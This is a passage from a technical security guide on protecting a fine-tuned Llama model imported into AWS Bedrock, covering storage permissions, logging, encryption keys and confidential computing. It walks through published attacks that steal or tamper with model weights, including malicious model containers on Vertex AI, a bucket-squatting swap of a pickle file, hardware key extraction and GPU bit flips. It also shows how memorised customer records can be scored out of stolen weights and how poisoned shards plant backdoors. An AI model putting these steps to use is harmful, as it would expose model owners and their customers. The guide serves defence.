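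The same problem can arise if the firm hires an outside company to scan its models. The scanning company assumes a role in the firm's account, and another client could give it the firm's role instead of their own. To prevent this, the company assigns each client a unique external ID and sends it with every request for that client. The firm's role accepts only requests with the firm's ID. The company has to choose the IDs, because a client who could choose their own could enter the firm's.

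### Importing from another account

When the bucket and the import job are in different accounts, both accounts have to give permission. AWS's *Cross-account access to Amazon S3 bucket for custom model import jobs* sets out the policies for a bucket encrypted with the customer's own key:

| Policy | Account | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket policy | Development | The import role can list and read the files |
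| Key policy | Development | The import role can decrypt with the key and look up its details |
| Import role's policy | Hosting | The same actions on the bucket and key |

Removing any one of these permissions stops future imports. None of them grants write access, so an attacker who takes over the hosting account can steal the package but can't alter it in the source bucket.

The firm should check AWS's samples here too. The account numbers in the text don't match those in the policies, and the role's identifier in the key policy is malformed. An engineer who copies the samples will get an error. Replacing the role with an asterisk to fix the error would be dangerous, because it could give other people access to the bucket or the key.

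If a contractor owns the bucket, the firm is safer importing from a verified copy in its own bucket, where it decides who can write.

### Keeping old versions and blocking new ones

With versioning turned on, S3 keeps the earlier version of a file when somebody uploads a new one under the same name. AWS recommends versioning for backups. If an intruder replaces the second shard, the firm can compare the two versions and restore the original.

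Somebody with permission to delete old versions can still erase the evidence. S3's Object Lock stops anyone from deleting or overwriting a locked version until a chosen date. In governance mode, people with a special permission can lift the lock early, but in compliance mode not even the account's root user can.

However, Object Lock doesn't prevent a bad import:

1. On Monday, the approver uploads the second shard and locks it.
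2. On Tuesday, an intruder uploads an altered shard under the same name. S3 keeps Monday's version and makes Tuesday's the current one.
3. On Wednesday, Bedrock imports the current version, which is the intruder's.

The firm also has to prevent new uploads. Once the approver has finished, a bucket policy can deny everyone permission to write to the import folder. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere. The policy stops anyone from adding a `chat_template.jinja`, which Object Lock would allow because it is a new file. Anyone who can edit the bucket policy can remove the denial, so very few people should have that permission.

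Write-once storage creates a problem for a model that may retain traces of customer records. If the firm later has to delete those records, it can't delete a package locked in compliance mode until the lock expires. The firm can limit this problem by locking the package only for as long as it expects to use the model.

### Private network endpoints

The firm can run the import through a virtual private cloud (VPC), its own network inside AWS. According to AWS's *(Optional) Protect custom model import jobs using a VPC*, Bedrock creates network interfaces in the firm's VPC, and the job reads the bucket through them. The VPC needs no internet connection if it has an S3 endpoint, a private route from the network to S3.

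The endpoint's default policy gives every user and service in the network full access to S3. An intruder on a machine there could use the endpoint to copy the weights to a bucket in their own AWS account. AWS's sample policy would block this upload because it allows only listing and reading in the bucket that holds the weights. It would also block programs in the network that use S3 for other purposes, so the firm should keep a separate network for imports.

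The firm can also configure the bucket to accept read requests only through the endpoint. A thief with valid credentials would then be unable to download the weights from outside the network. None of this protects against someone who has a machine inside the network and permission to read the bucket, or stops an intruder from replacing a file before the import.

### What the logs record

AWS CloudTrail records calls to AWS services. It separates management events, such as a change to a bucket's settings, from data events, such as reading a file. By default, it records bucket-level calls but not requests for individual files (AWS, *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*). The unrecorded calls include `GetObject`, `PutObject` and `DeleteObject`, which read, write and delete files (AWS, *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*).

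With the default settings, an intruder could copy all 16 GB or replace a shard without leaving an entry in CloudTrail. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* says that Bedrock import jobs and ordinary requests to a model are management events, which CloudTrail records by default with the caller's identity, the time and the IP address. The firm could therefore see who imported an altered model, but the logs would not show who had altered it.

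The firm should turn on data events for the model bucket. AWS charges for them, but the package has only about ten files, and hardly anyone should be reading them. These events deserve an alert:

| Event | Recorded by default | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| `CreateModelImportJob` | Yes | A new model is entering Bedrock |
| `PutBucketPolicy` | Yes | Somebody may be removing the block on writing |
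| `PutBucketLifecycle` | Yes | A lifecycle rule can delete old versions automatically |
| Changes to the encryption key's policy | Yes | They can let in a new reader or lock Bedrock out |
| `PutObject` or `DeleteObject` in the import folder | No | Nobody should change an approved package |
| `GetObject` by anyone but the service role | No | Somebody may be copying the weights |

The approver's own checks will set off the last alert, but the firm knows when those take place.

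The security company Elastic publishes a ready-made rule for the first event, *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered* (2026). Elastic advises investigators to confirm that the source bucket belongs to their organisation, that the caller is approved to import models, and that somebody requested the change. Despite its name, the rule triggers an alert for every successful import, whether or not the model is trusted. A firm that imports a model once a month can check each alert by hand. Elastic suggests that firms with frequent imports exempt their approved pipelines, but an intruder who controls an exempt pipeline won't trigger the alert.

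Automatic alerts can also fail. EventBridge, the AWS service that can trigger a response to a particular call, receives these events on a "best effort" basis, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock events*. The firm should therefore search the stored logs periodically as well. CloudTrail shows only the last 90 days unless the firm sets up a permanent record, and a backdoor could easily go unnoticed for longer than that. Keeping that record in a separate account makes it harder for an intruder to erase.

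In a cross-account import, AWS delivers the file-level logs to both the requesting account and the bucket's owner, if both have set up logging. The development account can then see every read by the hosting account.

### Who holds the encryption keys

S3 has automatically encrypted every new upload since January 2023. By default it manages the keys itself, so permission to read a file is enough to get it decrypted. If the firm encrypts the bucket with a customer managed key, a reader also needs permission to use that key. If an engineer then accidentally let the whole company read the bucket, most employees would still get an error because they couldn't use the key.

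According to AWS, it encrypts the imported copy by default with a key that customers can't view, manage or audit. If the firm adds a customer managed key, it controls that key through AWS's Key Management Service (KMS).

The firm's key doesn't encrypt the 16 GB directly. KMS generates a data key $k$, which encrypts the weights $W$, and the firm's key $K$ then encrypts the data key. AWS stores both results:

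$$E_k(W) \quad \text{and} \quad E_K(k)$$

To read the weights, Bedrock has to ask KMS to decrypt $E_K(k)$ each time it needs the data key. KMS agrees only if Bedrock has permission, which the firm gives through a grant. The grants work in this order:

1. When the firm submits the import job with its key, Bedrock creates a primary grant. It lets Bedrock check the key, generate and decrypt data keys, and create further grants.
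2. Bedrock creates a secondary grant with fewer permissions for the import. This grant ends as soon as the import finishes.
3. Bedrock creates other secondary grants to run the model, and each ends when its operation is complete.
4. When the firm deletes the model, the primary grant ends too.

The secondary grants are short-lived, which limits the harm if one part of Bedrock misuses its permission. The primary grant lasts as long as the model, possibly for years.

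The firm can revoke the grant or change the key's policy at any time, and Bedrock then loses access to the imported model. AWS doesn't say what happens to copies already loaded on its hardware, and these might keep answering requests for a while, so in an emergency the firm should also disconnect its application. Revoking access doesn't affect a thief who has already copied the decrypted weights. It also takes the assistant offline, so anyone who can change the key's policy can cause an outage.

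Deletion of the key becomes permanent after a waiting period of at least seven days. Every remaining copy of $E_k(W)$ is then unreadable, including any backups at AWS. This partly makes up for AWS's lack of a published deadline for erasing deleted models. The firm should use a different key for the source bucket, or it would lose its own copy too.

Encryption at rest, even with the firm's own key, doesn't keep the weights from anyone who has valid permission to read and decrypt them. It also doesn't detect changes made to a file before encryption. If an intruder uploads a poisoned shard, S3 encrypts it like any other file, and Bedrock decrypts it without an error.

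### How a malicious model could steal others on Vertex AI

In November 2024, The Hacker News (2024) reported that Unit 42 researchers had used a tampered model for theft in their own test project on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws.

One flaw involved custom jobs, which run a customer's code to tune a model. A user with permission to create these jobs could run code as a service agent, an account that Google manages and uses on the customer's behalf. By default, this agent could read, write and delete everything in the project's storage buckets and read all its database tables. An employee allowed only to tune models could therefore have stolen or altered any weights in the project.

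The other flaw let one model steal the rest. The attack went as follows:

1. The researchers exported a harmless model from Vertex AI. One of its files named a container image, the packaged software that runs the model.
2. They replaced the image with one that opened a reverse shell, then imported the altered model and deployed it.
3. Their code ran in a project that Google manages for the customer, under an account called `custom-online-prediction`. The account could read many things there but change nothing.
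4. With those permissions, they listed the images of the other deployed models and downloaded them.
5. They found that Google had copied every deployed model into storage buckets in the same managed project. They copied the contents, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models.

Google's console didn't let customers export these language models, but the restriction didn't apply to the underlying files. An attacker with read-only access could therefore steal the models.

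An attacker could publish such a model on a public hub. If somebody deployed it, the attacker would get every other model deployed in the same project. The researchers stole only their own models and don't claim to have reached another customer's. A thief might be unable to use an adapter made for a model that Google keeps private, but could use one made for Llama.

Unit 42 says Google fixed both flaws but doesn't describe the changes. The researchers advise customers to test new models in a separate project and to let very few people deploy models next to sensitive ones.

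A Bedrock package can't specify a container image, so anyone trying the same attack there would first need another way to run code, such as a flaw in the software that reads the package.

### Similar findings in 2026

In January 2026, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reported more problems with Vertex AI's default permissions, which let users with few permissions take over more powerful service agents in two parts of the platform.

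Unit 42's *Double Agents* examined one of those parts, Agent Engine, which runs AI agents. The researchers deployed a malicious agent that extracted the credentials of its default service agent. These credentials could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. The OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) dates the finding to 31 March. If the project also held a source bucket with fine-tuned weights, an attacker could have copied them without accessing the model service.

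Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses these accounts. It suggested that customers replace the default account with their own and give that account only the permissions it needs. Customers who keep the default account therefore still have to check what that account can read.

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw in Google's Python software for uploading models to Vertex AI. The flaw, published in June, allowed both tampering and theft. If the user didn't name a storage bucket, the software built a name from the project's identifier and the region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

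An attacker could create the bucket first, in their own project, and let everyone write to it. The victim's software would then upload the model there without a warning. In Hadad's test, a program swapped the model before Google read it:

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The victim's software uploads a 601-byte model |
| 0.80 seconds | The attacker's program detects the file |
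| 1.43 seconds | The program replaces it with a 2,945-byte pickle file that contains code |
| 2.46 seconds | Google's service reads the replacement |

The swap finished with about a second to spare. When the victim deployed the model, the code ran and sent the attacker a credential. The attacker needed only the identifier of the victim's project, which is often public, and not access to the project itself. The attack worked only if the victim hadn't already created the default bucket in that region.

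The stolen credential belonged to an account named `custom-online-prediction`, the same name as the account in ModeLeak. The credential could still read the files of other deployments in the managed project, and Hadad used it to copy a complete model with its trained weights. Google's earlier fix had evidently not removed this kind of access permanently, at least in the setup Hadad tested.

Google added a random ending to the bucket name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0 of the Vertex AI SDK. Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026).

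Versioning and write-once storage would not have helped the victim, because the attacker owned the bucket. The firm can guard against a similar mistake on AWS by checking who owns the bucket. S3 lets an uploader specify which account should own it and rejects the upload if the owner is different. The `aws:ResourceAccount` condition applies the same check when Bedrock reads the files.

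## What theft of weights gives an attacker, and what limits it

If somebody copies the weights, the firm can't get the copy back, and the damage depends on what was secret in them. Theft of a fine-tuned open model exposes only what fine-tuning changed, because the base weights are already public, whereas theft of a model that its developer has never released exposes all of its weights.

| What the thief gains | From a closed model | From the firm's fine-tuned Llama |
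|---|---|---|
| Free use | Everything the training cost | Only the fine-tuning, since the base is free |
| A version without safeguards | Possibly dangerous, because outsiders had no such version | Little, because anyone can do this to Meta's release |
| Memorised training data | Depends on the data | The most serious loss, because the data includes customer records |
| A copy for preparing attacks | Valuable | Valuable, because it matches the live assistant |
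| Material for an altered re-release | Valuable, because people want the model | Little, because few outsiders know the model exists |

Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, is mainly concerned about safeguards. In its 2025 report on the security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, it explains that a thief could run the model on other machines, where Anthropic could not monitor it. Anthropic also states in its policy that fine-tuning would probably make the safeguards easy to remove. Losing safeguards matters much less for the firm importing an 8-billion-parameter model, because a criminal who wants a model of that size without safeguards can download Llama and fine-tune it.

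A stolen copy also lets an attacker practise. The attacker can try thousands of prompts on the copy, without being logged or rate-limited, until one makes it promise a refund it shouldn't, and then send that prompt to the live assistant once. Anyone can already practise on Meta's original model, but prompts that work on the stolen copy are more likely to work on the live assistant.

### Finding customer records in a stolen model

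*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could probe a model trained on health records and reconstruct names, addresses, Social Security numbers and medical histories. Someone who has stolen the weights can do this more thoroughly than someone who can only ask the model questions, because they can compute the exact probability the model assigns to any text.

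The public base model makes the search easier still. Let $W$ be the firm's weights and $W_0$ Meta's. For a guessed piece of text $x$, the thief computes:

$$s(x) = \log p_W(x) - \log p_{W_0}(x)$$

A high score means that the firm's training made the text more likely. Suppose the thief knows a customer's name and wants the last four digits of their account number. There are 10,000 possibilities, and Meta's model should give each about the same probability. If the firm's model gives one ending a probability of 20%, about 2,000 times what chance would predict, that ending probably comes from the training data. The thief can score all 10,000 endings offline in minutes.

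Fine-tuning on support records makes the model assign somewhat higher probability to any text in that style, so the thief would compare a suspected record's score with the scores of invented records in the same format. The firm can run the same test on its own model before importing it, using real and invented records. If the real records score noticeably higher, the firm should remove the identifying details from the training data and train again. This also protects the firm if nobody steals the file, because a model can repeat memorised details to an ordinary user.

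### How long the transfer takes

A connection of 1 Gbit/s carries 125 MB a second. At that speed, an attacker could download the firm's 16 GB model in about two minutes, and a 200 GB model, the upper limit for text models on Bedrock, in about 27 minutes.

The private part can be far smaller. Suppose the firm trained a rank-16 adapter on two matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers, the query matrix and the value matrix, which are parts of the mechanism that relates tokens to each other. The query matrix is 4,096 × 4,096 and the value matrix is 1,024 × 4,096, so the adapter has this many parameters:

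$$32 \times 16 \times \big[(4096 + 4096) + (1024 + 4096)\big] = 6{,}815{,}744$$

At two bytes each, that is 13.6 MB, smaller than the package's `tokenizer.json`. The last column below shows how long each transfer would take if the firm let only 1 GB a day leave its network.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adapter | 13.6 MB | 0.1 seconds | 20 minutes |
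| The model, quantised to 4 bits | 4.2 GB | 34 seconds | 4 days |
| The merged model | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 16 days |
| A 200 GB model | 200 GB | 27 minutes | 200 days |

Deleting the adapter after merging wouldn't prevent its theft, because an intruder who can run programs with access to the merged weights can subtract Meta's original weights and factor the difference back into two thin matrices of about 14 MB. Full fine-tuning doesn't leave such a compact difference, so the thief would have to take more data or accept a less accurate copy.

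### Limits on outgoing traffic

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, a measure it calls egress bandwidth controls. Sending out a large model would either take a very long time or exceed the limit and attract attention, and security systems could then block the transfer. Anthropic describes this measure as more specific to model weights than its other controls, most of which follow established practice elsewhere.

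In 2025, Anthropic called these controls preliminary. It expected eventually to set limits so low that a thief would have great difficulty getting the weights out unnoticed, even after compromising much of its network. It reported that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn what data normally left its systems. It also said it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

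The method works because frontier models are large, so it does little to protect the firm's 14 MB adapter. A daily limit of 1 GB would probably disrupt the firm's ordinary work, and an attacker could still send the adapter out in 20 minutes. Stopping the theft would require treating 14 MB transfers as suspicious, but engineers send files of that size all day.

The firm can get more protection by restricting where data can go, as the S3 endpoint policy does for imports. A thief then cannot get even a small file out unless they can also read the firm's bucket from elsewhere.

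Another of Anthropic's controls would also work well for a small model. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. The firm could require the same for anyone who wants to read the adapter or the merged package. One stolen account would then not be enough to copy the file, whatever its size.

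### RAND's security levels

How far to take such measures depends on who might attack. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on frontier models by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, defines five security levels to help decide this. It covers 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. The report estimates how feasible each one is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

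*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes three of the five security levels. A developer at level 1 can withstand amateurs. Level 3 is meant to withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 to withstand a state that has made the developer a priority target.

Later work has concentrated on level 5, the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres. It assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach level 5 and argues that AI models will also make attackers with fewer resources more capable. If he is right, a firm that plans only for today's amateur attackers will end up with inadequate defences.

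RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to the methods behind a model, listing 44 ways to attack and five levels of its own. It points out that someone can pass on some of these insights in a brief conversation, so limiting network traffic can't contain them.

A firm with a customer-support model is an unlikely priority for a foreign intelligence service. Its realistic attackers are employees or contractors who already have access, and criminals who want the customer records, so the firm falls around level 3. Anthropic's 2025 measures similarly aimed to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically.

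### Keeping weights encrypted while the model runs

The storage service decrypts the weights before the model can run, and they then normally stay unencrypted in the server's memory. The cloud provider's administrators, or an intruder with the same powers, could in principle read them there. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features intended to prevent this.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes three properties that confidential computing provides. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the provider's software never has, and it detects tampering with that memory. It can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of what software the machine loaded when it started.

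With attestation, the firm can keep its decryption key until it knows which program will receive it:

1. The firm encrypts its model package and keeps the key in a service it controls.
2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor computes a digest, called a measurement, of the software it loads.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations, produces a signed report of its own.
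4. The firm's key service checks the signatures and compares the measurement $m$ with the approved value $m^*$.
5. If $m = m^*$, the service sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

An administrator who adds a program to copy the weights changes the measurement, so the key service doesn't send the key. But the measurement covers only the software loaded at launch, so if the weights arrive later, somebody could supply a different set. To prevent that, the approved software would have to compute the package's root digest and stop if it didn't match the one the firm signed. Attestation would then show that the running model came from the signed package, something a Bedrock customer can't verify.

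A backdoor would run just as well inside the protected memory, and a flaw in the approved software could still let an attacker in.

The protection also varies between hardware generations. According to Chrapek and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, but not data in the GPU's main memory. The direct links between H100s are also unprotected. Asad and Grunseid write that on the newer B200, weights stay encrypted both in GPU memory and on those links. They work for Confidential.ai and assumed the hardware was secure, so their tests measure only how the protection affects performance.

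### The performance cost

These figures come from different tests, so the differences between rows are only a rough guide.

| Hardware | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel server processor, no GPU | Llama 2 7B | 5–11% |
| One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| One B200, tuned software | 72-billion-parameter model | Under 1% |
| Four or eight B200s, tuned software | 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5–3% |
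| One B200, unmodified software | Answering requests | 35–39% |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

The large gap between tuned and unmodified software arises because each instruction a program sends to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds per instruction without protection and 15.7 with it. Their simulated model needed about 181 instructions for each step of producing text. Protection made each step take 2.4 times as long when the program sent the instructions one at a time, but only 4% longer when it recorded the sequence once and replayed it with a single command.

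*EnclaveX* (2026) describes tests of the chat version of the firm's base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a confidential H200. The penalty shrank as the server handled more requests at once and as inputs got longer. Chrapek and colleagues found the same on the H100. A support assistant that handles one short question at a time would therefore lose a larger share of its performance than a busy one, though it also has more capacity to spare.

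### Which services offer it

Chrapek and colleagues rented their confidential H100 from Azure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites Google Cloud's documentation for a similar machine. Customers install and run their own model server on both of these virtual machines, so a firm that chose one would lose the convenience of custom model import.

The grants that let Bedrock use the firm's encryption key include no documented attestation step. Bedrock receives permission based on its identity as a service, regardless of what software it is running, so the firm has to trust AWS not to misuse the decrypted weights and to keep intruders away from them.

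A customer who needs attestation should ask the import provider whether its servers use confidential GPUs, whether customers can check the attestation themselves, and whether the release of the customer's key depends on the result. Confidential GPUs alone give the customer little assurance, because the provider could still be the only one able to check the attestation.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

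*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first published in October 2025, on the processors that confidential computing depends on. The researchers put a small device between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. They built the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

The device sees only encrypted traffic, but the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same memory address always looks the same. The researchers used this to steal a key that Intel processors rely on to prove their identity:

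1. They recorded the encrypted form of every entry in a table of numbers that Intel's signing program uses.
2. They watched which encrypted entries the program read while it was signing.
3. Each entry revealed a few bits of a secret number, and one signing operation was enough to recover the key.

They could use that key to sign false measurements for any machine. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's checks while running a language-model application with no protection. They extracted other secret keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

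An attacker can therefore extract a key from a server they own, use it to pretend to be the firm's model server and ask for the decryption key, all without getting into the data centre that runs the firm's model. They would still need a copy of the encrypted package and a way to reach the key service.

TEE.fail followed two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on servers with older memory. According to Intel, WireTap also read encrypted traffic passively, while Battering RAM redirected memory accesses and could read and write protected data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that the technology isn't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

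The firm can reduce the risk by releasing its key only to specific processors that it knows are in a major provider's data centre. Some users of confidential computing have started to do this. The firm still has to trust the provider to keep intruders away from the hardware, but confidential computing protects against an administrator working remotely or an intruder who has only broken into the provider's software.

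### Changing weights in memory

An attacker who can't read or replace the model's files may still be able to damage the model while it is running. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses certain rows of memory rapidly, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

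Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to use Rowhammer on a discrete NVIDIA graphics card, the A6000. They shared the card with a victim running image-recognition models, arranged for the victim's weights to land on a vulnerable spot in memory, and flipped one bit. The most accurate of the five models fell from 80% accuracy to under 0.1%. They made up to 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour.

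One bit can do this much harm because of how computers store fractions. The image models used a 16-bit format with a 5-bit exponent, which sets the scale of the number. Flipping the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by $2^{16}$:

$$0.01 \times 2^{16} \approx 655$$

The firm's model uses bfloat16, which has an 8-bit exponent. The top exponent bit is in the same position, but flipping it multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$ and turns 0.01 into about $3 \times 10^{36}$. GPUHammer didn't include language models, but a weight that large would probably ruin most of Llama's answers. Flips in the less important bits had almost no effect on the image models.

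An attacker who can corrupt a GPU's memory may be able to steal a model's weights as well as break the model. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the tables that record which program owns which part of the GPU's memory. This let them read other programs' data, including a language model's weights, and change the code that multiplies matrices. Changing one instruction in that code reduced image models' accuracy to as little as zero without altering any weights.

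Both attacks needed error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory controller repair a single flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, it slows machine-learning programs by 3–10% and uses about 6% of the memory. GPUBreach reports that two unnamed cloud providers leave ECC off by default on such cards.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) showed that turning ECC on isn't enough. By accessing the chosen rows more intensively, the researchers produced at least 72,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer experiments. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. ECC can mistake three flips for one and repair the data wrongly. It detects two flips, but the card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut the program down, and the attacker can use the corrupted data in that time. After four days of preparation,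 the researchers took under two minutes to gain control of an A6000 with ECC on.

Whether the bit-flip attack in GPUHammer threatens an imported model depends on the hardware. GPUHammer reports no flips on the data-centre cards tested, which use a different type of memory from the A6000, or on newer cards with the same type. The attacker also has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. Confidential computing gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which rules out the paper's attack on the weights of another user sharing the GPU. AWS's import guides don't name the GPUs that serve imported models.

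A digest or signature can't reveal a bit flipped in memory, because the stored files stay the same. The firm could instead send the live assistant a few questions with known answers every few minutes. If the answers become nonsense, reloading the model from storage should restore it. A subtler change could pass this test, and GPUBreach cites earlier work that used bit flips to make language models ignore their safeguards.

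### Copying a model through its interface

An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining the weights file. They send the model many questions, save the answers and train another model to give similar ones.

The firm's choice of an open base makes its model easier to copy. An attacker can start from the same public Llama 3.1 8B and needs to reproduce only the effect of the firm's fine-tuning. In AWS's Salesforce case study, an imported model handled 232 requests a minute, a rate at which an attacker could collect 100,000 answers in just over seven hours. Souly and colleagues substantially changed a Llama model's behaviour with 1,000 examples, so 100,000 could be more than enough for a narrow task such as answering refund questions.

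| | Stealing the file | Copying through the interface |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | The exact weights | A model that gives similar answers to similar questions |
| Memorised records | The attacker can search for them offline | Only those that appear in the answers |
| A hidden backdoor | Comes with the weights | Probably not copied unless the questions contain the trigger |
| What the firm might notice | An unusual file read or transfer | An unusual number or pattern of questions |
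| Effect of confidential computing | Can prevent theft from memory | None |

Limits on outgoing traffic don't help either, because the answers are meant to reach customers. The firm has to limit how many questions each customer can ask and look for accounts that work through subjects systematically. It needs its own logs for this, because CloudTrail shows only that the firm's application called Bedrock, not which customer made the request. But an attacker can spread the questions over many accounts, and a determined one could probably stay under any limit that real customers would tolerate.
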